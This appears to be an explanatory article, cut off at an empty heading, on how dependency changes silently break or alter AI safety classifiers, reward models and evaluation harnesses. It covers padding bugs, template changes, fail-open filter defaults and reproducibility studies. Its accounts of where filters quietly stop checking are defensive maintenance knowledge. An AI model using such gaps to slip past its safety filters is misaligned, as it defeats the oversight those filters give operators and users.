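# Software decay in AI safety classifiers, reward models and evaluation tools

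## What software do safety classifiers, reward models and evaluation tools depend on?

Companies that build or deploy language models use safeguards, which are components that prevent or detect harmful behaviour. Safety classifiers and reward models are both safeguards. A safety classifier labels a text or an image as harmful or acceptable. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train another model or to choose between its answers. An evaluation harness runs tests that measure how well models and safeguards work, and reports the results.

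Like other software, safety classifiers, reward models and evaluation tools depend on libraries, model files, drivers and online services that other people maintain and keep changing. When one of these changes, the tool can break, or it can keep running but give different results, even though nobody has changed its own code. Programmers call this software decay, software rot, bit rot or dependency rot.

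### One example of each tool

Llama Guard is a family of safety classifiers from Meta. In an example from Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, a user asks for directions to the zoo and help stealing a llama. The classifier outputs only the word "unsafe" and, on a second line, S2, Meta's hazard code for non-violent crimes. A program around the classifier reads those two lines and refuses the request.

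Suppose someone asks a language model how to dispose of old medicines, and it writes two answers. Answer A recommends returning them to a pharmacy, and answer B recommends pouring them down the sink. A reward model scores each answer together with the question, giving, say, 2.1 for A and −0.4 for B. In the most common training formula, the probability that a person would prefer A is 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))), where a and b are the two scores. Here it is about 92%. The scores have no unit, and only the difference between them matters. A software fault that added the same amount to every score would therefore not change the ranking, but one that affected long answers more than short ones could reverse it.

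*Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 57 evaluation harnesses and distinguishes them from benchmarks. A benchmark consists of a test's tasks, data, correct answers and scoring rule. The harness is the software that loads the model and the data, runs the test, computes the score and reports it. XSTest, for instance, is a benchmark for exaggerated caution, and can be used to count how often a classifier flags harmless requests. Mozilla.ai, which publishes a library that wraps many safety classifiers, reports on its documentation page *Llama Guard* that Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 2.8% of XSTest's harmless items. Its results table names the exact version of the harness but marks the version of the dataset as "unspecified". Someone who repeats the test next year and gets 4% could not tell from the table whether the questions had changed.

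### From message to decision

A classifier like Llama Guard processes a message in seven steps, each of which depends on something outside the classifier's own code.

| Step | What happens | Outside part |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | The conversation becomes one long text with instructions around it | Template file; the library that fills it in |
| Tokenizer | The text becomes a list of numbers, one per word or word fragment (token) | Tokenizer file and library |
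| Weights | The model's learned numbers load into memory | Model file, usually from a hosting site |
| Inference engine | A program computes a probability for every possible next token | The engine, numerical libraries, graphics driver, graphics processor (GPU) |
| Output score | Code picks out the probability that matters | Wrapper library, or the reply format of a hosted service |
| Threshold | Code compares the score with a fixed cut-off | A setting that someone chose for one version of the model |
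| Decision | The message passes, or the program blocks or logs it | The application or gateway in front of the model |

The contents of the template can change the classifier's verdict. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* prescribes a sentence that sets the task, a list of fourteen hazard categories, the conversation, and a closing instruction that the first line of output must read "safe" or "unsafe". One version checks what the user wrote and another checks what the model answered. Hugging Face's *LlamaGuard-4 (based on v4.51.3)*, a release note for the widely used Transformers library, gives an example in which the model labels a question about making a bomb "unsafe", under category S9. When S9 and two other categories are left out of the template, the model labels the same question "safe". The example omits them deliberately, to show a feature for applications that do not need every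 category, but a library that dropped a category by accident could change the verdict in the same way.

A model needs the tokenizer it was trained with, because its weights were fitted to the numbers that tokenizer produces. Llama Guard 4 uses the same tokenizer as Meta's Llama 4 models. It has 12 billion weights, which fit on a single GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. Weights are stored in a file, and the file's format affects security. The older pickle format can run code when a program loads the file, while safetensors stores only numerical arrays and descriptive data.

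A model's name does not fully identify the weights in use. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the model card for the previous generation, describes a compressed version that stores the weights less precisely and takes up about 40% less space. On Meta's English test of user prompts, the full version flagged 5.7% of harmless prompts and the compressed version flagged 4.5%. The full version caught 80.5% of harmful answers in other languages, compared with 78.5% for the compressed version. Meta notes that these differences are small, but an operator who swaps one file for the other slightly changes how the classifier behaves.

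Next comes the inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, and engines can differ enough in their arithmetic to alter some results. What the engine produces is a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The score is then

p = exp(u) / Σ exp(zⱼ),

where u is the model's raw output for the token "unsafe" and the sum runs over the raw outputs zⱼ for all tokens. Meta's model card describes reading this probability at the first token of the output. A user of the model, LuisVasquezBSC, in *Tutorial*, found a snag: the output actually began with blank space (two line breaks), so simple code that read the first position was measuring the wrong thing. The remedy was to add the two line breaks to the end of the prompt, so that the next token had to be the verdict. With that correction, a harmless exchange about how to "kill" a process in Linux scored 0.00004. This is one user's report about one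 model, though it comes with code that anyone can run. It also suggests how thin the ice is. A new release of the template that added or removed a line break could move the score to the wrong position, and nothing would raise an error.

The threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, a guide to connecting one commercial classifier to a gateway that routes requests to many models, recommends flagging anything that scores 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Other wrappers use the classifier's text output instead of a score. Mozilla.ai's wrapper blocks a message if the output contains the word "unsafe" and accepts it otherwise. It would therefore accept a message if the output were empty or a line of gibberish, which a broken template might well produce.

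With a hosted classifier such as Cygnal, most of this path runs on the vendor's machines, and the customer sees a number. A reward model that a developer runs locally needs the same template, tokenizer, weights and engine, but it outputs a score instead of a verdict. A harness needs these components for the model it is testing and also for the judge model, if it uses a language model to grade the answers. Zhao and colleagues also list the datasets and outside scoring services that a harness has to reach.

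### Where the idea of software decay comes from

Software decay is a loss of function, or a change of behaviour, in unchanged code because something it depends on has changed. Programmers have long jokingly called this "rot". *Dealing With Software Collapse* (2019), by Konrad Hinsen, a researcher at the French research agency CNRS, traces the word to the 1983 edition of the *Hacker's Dictionary*. Hinsen preferred "collapse" because "rot" suggests that the program itself has changed, as food does, when in fact it has stopped working because of a change in what it depends on, like a house in an earthquake.

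Hinsen had first used the term two years earlier in a blog post, *Sustainable software and reproducible research* (2017), which divides the software of computational science into four layers. From bottom to top, these are operating systems and compilers, general scientific libraries such as NumPy, the tools of a particular discipline, and scripts written for a single project. A change in any layer can break the layers above it. The top layer is the most exposed, since almost nobody maintains a project's scripts once the project is over. Hinsen was writing about science in general, but the layers fit AI safeguards fairly well too. A graphics driver is at the bottom, followed by a numerical library such as PyTorch, then Transformers or vLLM, and finally the wrapper that reads a classifier's "unsafe" output, or the scripts behind a published safety benchmark.

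The post also lists four options for developers: accept that the software will be short-lived and start again after a collapse, repair damage as it appears, make the program robust against changes below it, or build on stable foundations. Hinsen thought that most developers choose one of the first two, and knew of no proven technique for the third. Hinsen also wrote that scientific software has few if any security concerns, so it can do without the constant security fixes that destabilize other software. A public-facing classifier does have security concerns, so it needs those fixes.

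An earlier and more influential source is *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google. They borrowed the term "technical debt" from the programmer Ward Cunningham, who coined it in 1992 for the extra work that moving quickly now creates later. They argued that machine learning has all the maintenance problems of ordinary code and some of its own. The learning part of a mature system might be at most 5% of the code, and the rest is "glue code" that moves data in and out of general-purpose packages. They also described a principle called "Changing Anything Changes Everything": a model mixes all its inputs together, so changing one can alter the effect of the others.

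Two of the paper's examples apply closely to safeguards, although they were meant for advertising and spam systems. First, if a person sets a threshold by hand and the model behind it later changes, the old threshold may no longer be valid. Second, a model that has learned to work with a badly calibrated input will misbehave when someone corrects that input without notice. The paper relies on its authors' experience with live systems and contains no measurements, so it gives good reason to look for decay in safeguards but does not show how common it is.

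### What software decay is not

A problem usually called drift can look like software decay. In drift, the software stays the same but the inputs become less like the model's training data. Meta notes in its model card for Llama Guard 3 that some categories, including elections and defamation, may require up-to-date factual knowledge. A classifier from 2024 can misjudge a false claim about a 2026 election even if every library it depends on is unchanged. Rerunning the classifier on old messages distinguishes drift from decay. If last year's messages still get the same scores, the software is probably sound and the world has changed, but if the scores differ, something the classifier depends on has changed.

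The other problem is contamination, in which a test's questions have leaked into the training data of the model being tested. Zhao and colleagues list it as a known threat to evaluation because it inflates scores. The harness may be working perfectly in such a case, and no repair to it would correct the scores.

### Dependencies, versions and containers

A dependency is anything a program needs to work. A direct dependency is needed by the program itself, and an indirect one is needed by another dependency. Indirect dependencies can cause trouble. For example, the company Fiddler sells a filter for passwords and personal data, which customers can run through the LiteLLM gateway. LiteLLM needs a web service library called FastAPI, which a customer may never have heard of. FastAPI's developers removed an internal function that LiteLLM 1.96 still used. LiteLLM's requirements allowed the newer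 version of FastAPI, so a fresh installation fetched it and crashed on startup, and the filter never ran.

Version numbers are supposed to show when a new release may break existing code. Under a convention called semantic versioning, each release has three numbers. The first goes up for a breaking change (one that makes existing code fail or behave differently), the second for new features that leave old code working, and the third for small fixes. The convention relies on developers to follow it, and it covers only the public parts of a library, not its internals. It also allows any change while the first number is zero, as FastAPI's is.

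A safeguard can depend on a preview version of a library when it is first released. Meta put Llama Guard 4 on the hosting site Hugging Face on April 29, 2025, according to NVIDIA (2025), which hosts a copy. At first, users had to install a preview build of the Transformers library to run it, and Hugging Face warned that the preview did not follow semantic versioning. Support in a regular release was planned for version 4.52.0. Code from those first weeks predates Transformers 5.0.0, a breaking release.

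Pinning means requiring an exact version of a dependency. Fiddler advised a looser restriction, keeping FastAPI below version 0.140.7 until LiteLLM releases a fix. A lock file records the exact version of every dependency, including indirect ones. These methods don't help with undeclared dependencies. Mozilla.ai's wrapper leaves out Llama Guard 4 partly because the wrapper doesn't declare the image-processing libraries the model needs. An earlier copy of the documentation, *LlamaGuard*, listed the model as supported.

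A container is a packaged copy of a program together with its libraries and most of its operating system. It keeps the versions of this software fixed, provided that the user requests a specific version of the container. The instructions in project-free-llama's *Llama Guard 3 1B*, a third-party copy of the classifier, use an SGLang container with the tag "latest", which means whichever version is newest that day. Containers also leave out the graphics driver. The essay *Code that Doesn't Rot*, by a programmer who had worked in a deep-learning laboratory, describes research code that other people could no longer run after six months. Containers fixed the broken Python packages, but the code needed a GPU to run at a usable speed, so the container had to use the host machine's driver, which brought back the version problem.

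### Three outcomes, and what happens to the message

When a dependency changes, the program may simply stop, as LiteLLM did. That is inconvenient, but somebody notices.

The program may instead keep running but produce different results without an error, which is called a silent change. Fiddler documents several silent changes that depend on the gateway's version. For example, LiteLLM gateways older than version 1.97.0 do not extract the text of files that an AI agent has read, so the filter never scans it. The filter and its settings are the same with older and newer versions. Silent changes are even harder to spot in an evaluation harness. Zhao and colleagues observe that ordinary software tests pass or fail, whereas an evaluation usually produces an average, so a fault can appear as a small shift in the score.

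A service that the program needs can also disappear when its owner retires a hosted model or closes down. Pinning doesn't help in that case, because the customer never had a copy.

Any of these can stop a classifier from running, so developers have to decide what happens to messages it can't check. A system that fails open lets them through, which keeps the product available. One that fails closed blocks them, so a fault in the classifier becomes an outage for every user.

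Vendors differ on what happens when a safety filter fails, and many fail open, letting requests through unfiltered. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, on its Azure OpenAI service, says that if the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering. The reply carries the normal success code, and the customer's program has to check inside it for an error note. LiteLLM's connection to Cygnal also fails open by default and logs the failure, while LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard*, a guide to another classifier on the same gateway, lists failing closed, or blocking the request, as the default. Two filters in one configuration file can therefore behave in opposite ways during the same network fault. Fiddler's filter has an additional setting for timeouts and internal errors, which also defaults to open for compatibility with older installations.

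The term "fail-safe" can also mislead. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library uses it for the default mode, in which a check that cannot run is treated as having found nothing. The stricter mode is called "fail-secure". OpenAI's example of such a failure is an invalid model name, and a valid name can become invalid when the provider retires the model. An application in the default mode would then keep answering users without that check. Cygnal's connection to LiteLLM has a similar weakness, because LiteLLM treats a score that arrives as text instead of a number as a check that failed to run. If the vendor began sending scores as text, every request would pass, and the only sign would be a line in the log.

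## How often does older machine-learning code still run and give the same result?

The large studies of software decay in machine learning used competition entries and research code. None were designed to sample safeguards, so their results apply to safety classifiers, reward models and evaluation harnesses only by analogy.

The most direct study uses Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions. Many entrants submit a notebook, a file of code divided into cells that run one after another. The notebook trains a model and writes predictions, which Kaggle scores. Because Kaggle keeps the score, a researcher can rerun the notebook years later and see whether it still does as well. Jin, Wang and Nie (2026), in *Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility*, reran 12,106 notebooks in a recent version of Kaggle's own container, and 26% matched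 their old score. When they then tried the common remedy of downgrading each notebook's libraries to versions from the time of its submission, only 12% matched.

The second figure is weak evidence against going back to old versions, because the researchers had to guess what the old versions were.

### A break in XGBoost

One notebook in the study came from a December 2021 competition to sort rows of data into seven classes, numbered 1 to 7. It used XGBoost, a popular library for models built from decision trees, and got 87.5% of its predictions right. When Jin and colleagues reran the unchanged notebook on the same data, the training step crashed because newer versions of XGBoost require class numbers to start at 0. Subtracting 1 from each label avoids that error.

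A small XGBoost safety classifier with hazard categories numbered from 1 would break in the same way the next time someone retrained it.

### What counted as a match

The researchers started from 51,743 notebooks in 75 competitions, the oldest from September 2016 and none later than May 2025. They kept the Python notebooks that had finished on Kaggle within ten minutes, earned a nonzero score and used only the competition's own data. Every notebook in the final sample had therefore worked at least once. This is a strength, because a lot of research code may never have run on any machine but its author's.

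Training usually involves random numbers, so the same notebook can score slightly differently each time. Jin and colleagues ran each one up to ten times and applied a t-test, which sets the gap between the new scores and the old one against the spread of the new scores:

t = (m − k) / (s / √n),

where m is the average of the n new scores, s is their standard deviation and k is the score on Kaggle. If the gap was small enough to be chance, at the usual 5% level, the notebook counted as reproducible. Some notebooks gave exactly the same score every time, which leaves no spread to compare with. Those counted as reproducible if the new score was within 10% of the old one.

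The runs also continued past errors. If one cell crashed, the next cell still ran, and the notebook could still write its predictions.

| Outcome | Recent container | Downgraded libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Score matched, no errors | 1,271 | 972 |
| Score matched despite errors | 1,900 | 515 |
| No errors, but a different score or no valid predictions | 636 | 879 |
| Errors, and a different score or no valid predictions | 8,002 | 9,151 |
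| Timeout, failed installation or unsaved output | 297 | 589 |

Most of the failures were obvious. In the recent container, 6,592 notebooks, more than half of the sample, produced no valid predictions file. The cases closest to a silent change were 580 notebooks that ran without errors and wrote their predictions but missed the old score. They make up 5% of the whole sample and 31% of the notebooks that ran cleanly and wrote predictions. The second figure is perhaps more useful, because someone who sees a clean run is likely to trust the result.

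Libraries seem to be the main cause of the crashes. Two annotators inspected 368 of the notebooks that the team later ran through an automated repair tool. They attributed 55% of the original crashes to libraries and 39% to other parts of the environment.

### How firm are the 26% and the 12%?

Of the 3,171 notebooks counted in the 26%, 1,900 raised errors while running. Many of these errors may be harmless, such as a chart that fails to draw after the notebook has written its predictions. But if a match required a run without errors, the figure would be 10.5%.

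The statistical test is also looser than the word "reproducible" suggests, because failing to detect a difference is weaker than showing that two scores are the same. If a notebook's old score is 0.85, it fails when ten new runs average 0.845 with a standard deviation of 0.002 (t is about −8), but passes when they average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.1 (t is about −1.6). Under the 10% rule, it also passes if every run scores 0.77, though the operator of a safety classifier would be unlikely to call that the same result.

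The grading method biases the result in the other direction. Kaggle doesn't publish the test answers for most competitions, so the researchers used a substitute from MLE-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, which sets aside part of Kaggle's training data as a new test set. The notebooks therefore trained on less data than before and were scored on different test items, so even a perfectly preserved notebook could miss its old score. The repaired XGBoost notebook scored 0.938, up from 0.875, which would still pass the 10% rule, but we can't tell from those two scores how much of the rise came from the newer library and how much from the new test set. With biases in both directions, it's hard to say whether 26% is too high or too low.

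The 12% figure has a more specific problem, which is that Jin and colleagues had to infer what each original container had held, because Kaggle no longer offers containers more than two years old for download. A tool listed the packages named in each notebook's import statements. For each package, a rule picked the newest version released before the submission date, and another rule chose the Python version, also by date. The researchers then installed the chosen packages and Python version inside the recent container.

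Such a reconstruction can go wrong in several ways. The newest release on a given day may not be the one Kaggle had installed. The rules covered only packages that the notebook imported, so an indirect dependency could be a much later version. The reconstruction did not change the operating system or the graphics driver. For 365 notebooks, the old environment could not be built because some versions conflicted or were no longer available, or because installation took more than half an hour.

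The table also shows that the number of notebooks that ran without errors hardly changed, from 1,907 in the recent container to 1,851 with downgraded libraries. Most of the fall from 26% to 12% came from notebooks that had matched their score despite errors, which dropped from 1,900 to 515. This may be because Kaggle's container includes a large collection of packages, while the rebuilt environments contained only those the tool had inferred. If so, the notebooks with downgraded libraries failed more because packages were missing than because the libraries were older.

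The 12% figure is decent evidence that guessing an old environment from a date works badly, but it doesn't cover lock files saved while the program still worked.

### Other reruns, with other tests

Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, tried to run the code packages that accompany papers at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference. They worked by hand and made repairs as they went. Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, used a fully automatic process to run the notebooks and made no repairs.

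*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) tried to reproduce highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, writing new code where the original authors had not shared theirs. In *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), five people independently reran results from papers at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference.

| Study | Sample | Test of success | Result |
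|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 12,106 Kaggle notebooks | No detected difference from the old score | 26% |
| Muttakin and colleagues | 100 packages from ICSE papers, 2015–2024 | The whole package runs; its results match the paper | 40 ran fully, and 14 of those matched |
| Samuel and Mietchen | 27,271 notebooks found, 15,817 tried | Runs without errors; output is identical | 1,203 ran, and 879 of those were identical |
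| Gundersen and colleagues | 30 AI papers, 22 attempted | Same results or same conclusions within 40 hours of work | 6 reproduced, 5 partly |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,463 results from 36 ICML papers | Published score lies in the range that five reruns predict | 70% |

The success rates range from about 6% of the biomedical notebooks tested to 70% of the ICML results, and a good part of that difference comes from how the studies defined success. Samuel and Mietchen required identical output, which a notebook that uses randomness will often fail to produce. Wang and colleagues accepted a published score if it was within about three standard deviations of the average rerun score or within 1% of that average, whichever range was wider.

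The effort spent on getting code to run matters as much. Muttakin and colleagues spent about 650 hours on 100 packages and got 40 to run. Only 13 of the 100 ran without any changes, which is not far from the 8% of biomedical notebooks that ran automatically. Results from older attempts also vary. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) cites one in which researchers got the code from 48% of 601 computer-science papers to run, and *Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility* cites another in which 24% of public notebooks on GitHub ran.

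The studies disagree about whether documentation helps. Gundersen and colleagues reproduced, at least in part, 86% of the papers that shared both code and data, but only 33% of those that shared data alone. They found that poor documentation of the code, or uncertainty about its version, made no difference as long as the code was available. That would be encouraging for people who inherit old safeguards, but the 86% comes from only seven papers. Muttakin and colleagues had more cases and found the opposite. Only 8% of packages that lacked system requirements, a list of dependencies and version numbers ran fully, compared with 79% of packages that included all three. Their result deserves more weight on the narrow question of whether old software will start.

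### Failed reruns that have nothing to do with decay

The ICML papers were less than a year old when the five people reran them. Even so, missing files, dependency problems or defects in the code blocked 12.7% of the results, and another 12.5% ran but gave numbers that did not fit the published score. Hardly any of these failures can be due to long-term decay. A study of ten-year-old code will also include failures like these, which were there from the start.

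Of the 15,817 attempts to run the biomedical notebooks, 6,588 stopped because Python could not find or import a package, which was the most common kind of error. Samuel and Mietchen attribute this mainly to missing dependencies. In another 1,249 notebooks, the code tried to open a file that wasn't there, often because the author had used a path that existed only on their own computer. Containers helped only partly. Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues reran 443 of the notebooks in containers for *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (2026), and 59 finished without errors, while 15 matched the original results in every cell.

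Sometimes a rerun fails because of whoever does it. Wang and colleagues gave four AI models, working as agents, the original code for the 1,029 results that people had already reproduced. The agents reproduced 76.4% of them on average, and 92.6% when given a repaired and better documented version of the code. In *RECLAIM* (2026), the best agent reproduced 41% of machine-learning papers released with code, data and trained weights, 27% of those without weights and 12% of those without code. These figures likewise reflect the agent's ability as well as the papers' reproducibility.

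*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an audit at a 2026 conference in which an agent checked 133 tables and figures in 36 papers. The agent succeeded with 48 and failed with 85. For 68 of the 85 failures, the audit concluded that the authors had nothing to fix or explain. Private data or a very long computation can prevent a full rerun even when the code is good. Three of the 48 successful checks still turned up something that needed the authors' attention.

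The largest effort of this kind took place over 19 days in July and August 2026. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) describes how volunteers used coding agents to try to reproduce conference papers and an automated judge assessed the results. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, the judge verified at least one claim in 51% of 2,226 papers, found 266 fully reproduced, and found a false or contested claim in 23%. But independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers. Dong and colleagues also report that the organisers withdrew one negative verdict after finding that the rerun had compared running times in different units.

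### The 77-point change in scikit-learn

Reruns of this kind mostly catch crashes, but some changes alter results without raising an error. For example, *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 97 studies, repeats a finding that changes to the default settings of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, can move accuracy by up to 77 percentage points.

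*Unboxing Default Argument Breaking Changes in 1 + 2 Data Science Libraries* (Montandon, Silva and colleagues, 2024) includes a short script, written as an illustration, that sorts about 18,000 newsgroup posts into 20 topics. The script uses a support vector classifier with almost every setting at its default. Its accuracy was 0.05 with scikit-learn 0.21 and 0.82 with version 0.22.

The default that changed is called gamma. The classifier measures how similar two posts are by

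K = exp(−γd²),

where d is the distance between the posts' word counts and γ is gamma. In version 0.21, the default gamma was 1 divided by the number of features. Each word in the vocabulary is a feature here, and there are more than 100,000 of them, so gamma was tiny and K came out close to 1 for every pair of posts. To the classifier they all looked alike. With 20 topics, an accuracy of 5% is about what guessing would achieve. Version 0.22 also divides by the variance of the data, which is very small in this case, and that makes gamma large enough to tell the posts apart.

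The update improved the result by 77 points. Moving the script back to the older version would undo that gain, also without raising an error. The figure is a single example that the researchers chose because the effect was large, though the words "up to" make it sound like the top of a measured range.

Montandon and colleagues found 77 changed defaults in scikit-learn, 58 of which could alter a program's behaviour. Of 194,099 public notebooks that used the library, 35% relied on at least one of the 77. The share was 21% for the data library pandas and about 0.1% for the numerical library NumPy. These notebooks might now give different results, but the researchers only searched the code for affected settings and did not rerun it, so the study does not show how many results changed or by how much.

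The scikit-learn release notes, *Version 0.22.2.post1*, list methods that may produce a different model from the same data and settings. The program keeps running after the update, so someone who doesn't read the notes gets no signal that the model may have changed.

A content filter trained with scikit-learn could have the same problem, though none of these studies tested one. A trained filter keeps its original gamma, so the problem would appear when its owner retrained it on new examples after a scikit-learn update. The owner might well blame the new examples for the change.

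### What this means for maintained safeguards

Nobody was paid to keep most of this code working, whereas a company that uses a safety classifier in its product has staff who fix it when it crashes. The 26% figure therefore can't tell us how many deployed safeguards still work. It is probably a better guide to safeguards that nobody maintains, such as an old classifier on a hosting site or the scripts behind a published safety benchmark, although there are separate figures for how often benchmarks still run.

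Maintenance protects less against changes that raise no error, because nothing prompts anyone to look for them. The 580 Kaggle notebooks that ran without errors but did not reproduce their original scores may therefore be more relevant to a well-run safeguard than the thousands that crashed. However, it is impossible to say how many of the 580 really gave different results, because they were scored with a substitute grader.

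The Kaggle notebooks trained their models from scratch, so any change in how a library trains models could affect their results. A deployed classifier usually loads fixed weights and avoids that risk until someone retrains it. In another respect, the notebooks were less likely to break, because the researchers had excluded any that used outside data, whereas many safeguards rely on hosted services.

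None of the studies gives a rate of decay. The 26% covers notebooks up to almost nine years old, all rerun in the same recent container. That figure could mean that three quarters of them broke within a year and the rest lasted indefinitely, or that a few more broke every month. An operator deciding how often to check a safeguard would need to know which pattern is right. Researchers would have to rerun the same programs on several dates to find out.

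Samuel and Mietchen ran collections of notebooks in 2021 and 2023. Among notebooks whose dependencies installed successfully, the share that hit an error rose from 84% to 88%. But the second collection was nearly three times as large, so the added notebooks could account for the whole increase.

The share of ICSE packages that ran did not fall steadily with age. All four from 2015 and 2016 failed to run, but 8 of the 11 from 2021 ran fully, compared with only 7 of the 22 from 2024. However, Muttakin and colleagues could sample only packages that were still online, and older packages seem less likely to be online. In papers from 2024, 200 of the 213 links still led to a package, compared with 17 of the 47 in papers from 2015.

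## How can a library update change a safety score without an error?

A library turns each message into tokens, marks the ones the model should ignore, and selects the number used as the safety score. If an update changes any of these steps, the same message can get a different score from the same weights. The result is still a valid number, so it doesn't trigger an error.

### From internal values to a score

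A language model's last layer produces a list of numbers for every token, known as the token's hidden state. Many classifiers and reward models add one small layer on top. It multiplies the hidden state h by a set of learned weights w and adds a constant b:

s = w · h + b

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

The raw score s can be any number, and p is the estimated probability that the message is harmful. A reward model usually outputs s without converting it to a probability. Llama Guard has no extra layer and generates its verdict as the next word, which it computes from the same kind of hidden state.

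Suppose a message has a raw score of 0.30, which gives a probability of 0.574. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 blocks the message. After a library update, the raw score falls to −0.10 and the probability to 0.475, so the filter lets the message through.

A probability threshold t corresponds to a raw score cutoff of ln(t / (1 − t)), which is 0 for a threshold of 0.5 and about 2.2 for a threshold of 0.9. If an update lowers every raw score by 0.4, the filter stops blocking messages whose old scores were less than 0.4 above the cutoff. Clearly harmful and clearly harmless messages get the same decision as before, so a test set of mostly easy cases would show almost no change.

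Each token has its own hidden state, and the library must compute the score from one of them. In GPT-2, Llama and similar models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The last token's hidden state is therefore the only one that reflects the whole message, and the library normally computes the score from it.

Finding the last token is harder when a program handles several messages at once. A GPU processes such a batch as a rectangular block of numbers, so all the messages must have the same length. The library adds padding tokens to the left or right of the shorter ones. It also supplies an attention mask, a row of ones and zeros where each zero marks a padding token for the model to ignore.

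BioGPT, a model for biomedical text, had a fault in this step until June 2026. Its classification code looked for the last real token by counting the real tokens and subtracting 1. For a four-token message with padding on the right, that gives position 3 (counting from 0), which is correct. With eight padding tokens on the left, the message occupies positions 8 to 11, so position 3 is padding. Sun calls the resulting scores "silently wrong" in *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification*. Almost a year and a half earlier, Rocketknight1 (2025) had revised this step across the Transformers library in *Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models*, but the fault remained in BioGPT.

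A fix like this also changes the scores of everyone who was using the affected kind of padding, so they may need new thresholds.

A change to the chat template can also alter the score. Meta requires the input to Llama Guard 4 to leave out the assistant's reply when the classifier is checking the user's message, and to include both when it is checking the reply. If a library dropped the last turn by mistake, the classifier would classify the question instead of the answer. It would then return a normal "safe" for a harmful answer to an innocent question.

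### A GPT-2 classifier after a security upgrade

In 2025, a team asked for help on Hugging Face's forum because its text classifier gave different scores after the team upgraded the Transformers library. It had to upgrade because older versions had vulnerabilities. The classifier was a fine-tuned distilgpt2, a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2, with a linear layer on top. The team didn't say what the classifier was for, and nothing suggests it was a safety filter.

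The thread *Inconsistent GPT2Model results between transformers versions* includes a short test that anyone can repeat. The team left-padded the four-token text "DAVID DAVIS" to twelve tokens and ran distilgpt2 on it with Transformers 4.50.0 and then 4.52.3, keeping the same version of PyTorch.

| Hidden state | Version 4.50.0 | Version 4.52.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First padding token, first two values | −0.3115, 0.1157 | −0.0724, 0.4212 |
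| Last real token, first two values | −1.3633, 0.0839 | −1.3633, 0.0839 |

The values for the real tokens stayed the same, but the values for the padding changed. If the team's linear layer had used only the last real token, the score would not have changed. The layer must have been using the padding positions too, perhaps by averaging all twelve hidden states. In that case, two thirds of the average would have come from padding.

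Hidden states at padding positions are a by-product of the calculation. A padding token at the start of a text has no real token before it to attend to, so its values depend on how the code handles that case. A developer can rewrite that code without changing the results for any real word, and may well think the change has no visible effect. Another forum user, John6666, replied that the code for masks and attention seemed to have changed significantly, although the release notes did not mention it.

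*GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions* reports that the team's earlier upgrade, from Transformers 4.41.0 to 4.42.0, also changed the model's outputs at padding positions but not at real words. The team attributed this to Transformers changing its default from its plain attention code, called "eager", to a faster version called "sdpa". For the second upgrade, the team explicitly requested the eager code, but the scores still changed.

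John6666 suggested a patch that restored the old mask functions at runtime, but it didn't change the output. The next suggestion was to keep a private copy of the old GPT-2 code. The team eventually used version 4.51.3, which was new enough to meet its security rules and avoided the problem for the time being.

That was a stopgap, because the team expected to have to rebuild its classifier on the newest version eventually. It had come to believe that this version handled masks correctly and the old one did not. The old values at the padding positions may have been wrong, but the classifier had learned from them, and it performed worse with the corrected ones.

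### How much padding can matter

Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), researchers at Amazon, measured this kind of effect in ordinary text classifiers, though not in safety filters. For *Same Text, Different Prediction*, they trained 180 classifiers on film reviews, news and short messages labelled by emotion. They then kept the weights and text fixed and changed only how the software ran the models.

The amount of padding had the largest effect. It changed 20% of the labels from classifiers built on GPT-2, whose inputs were padded on the left, but none from those built on BERT, whose inputs were padded on the right.

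The cause was how GPT-2 represents word order. The model adds a learned list of numbers to each token, chosen by the token's position number. If the software counts positions from the start of the padded block, a message of L tokens padded on the left to a width of T gets positions T − L to T − 1. A four-token message gets 8 to 11 in a block of twelve but 16 to 19 in a block of twenty, so the model receives a different input. Many systems pad each batch to the length of its longest message, so one user's long message could change the label on another user's short one.

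High confidence only partly protected decisions from being reversed. When a two-class model gave its chosen label a probability of at least 98%, changing the padding still reversed 51 of 46,006 decisions. Rounding differences reversed none at that level of confidence. Kasa and colleagues also chose thresholds under one padding policy and applied them under another, which changed 18.5% of the threshold decisions.

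They also seem to have reproduced the forum team's fault. When a GPT-2 classifier averaged over all positions, including padding, rearranging a batch without changing its size changed 28 of 64 labels. No label changed when the classifier read the correct token or averaged only over real tokens.

Most current guard models should be safe from the position-number problem. Llama and Qwen models use rotary positions, for which only the distance between tokens matters, so shifting every token by the same amount makes no difference. Kasa and colleagues tested a Qwen3 model with padding on the left and found no changed labels in 29,463 comparisons. An older filter built on GPT-2 could still be affected.

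The remedy for GPT-2 is to number only the real tokens, starting from 0, but the model has to be trained that way. Kasa and colleagues applied the new numbering to fifteen finished models without retraining them. Padding then changed only one label in 29,463, but five of the models had begun to give every text the same label, which would make a filter useless even though it would pass any stability test.

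### The RewardBench investigation

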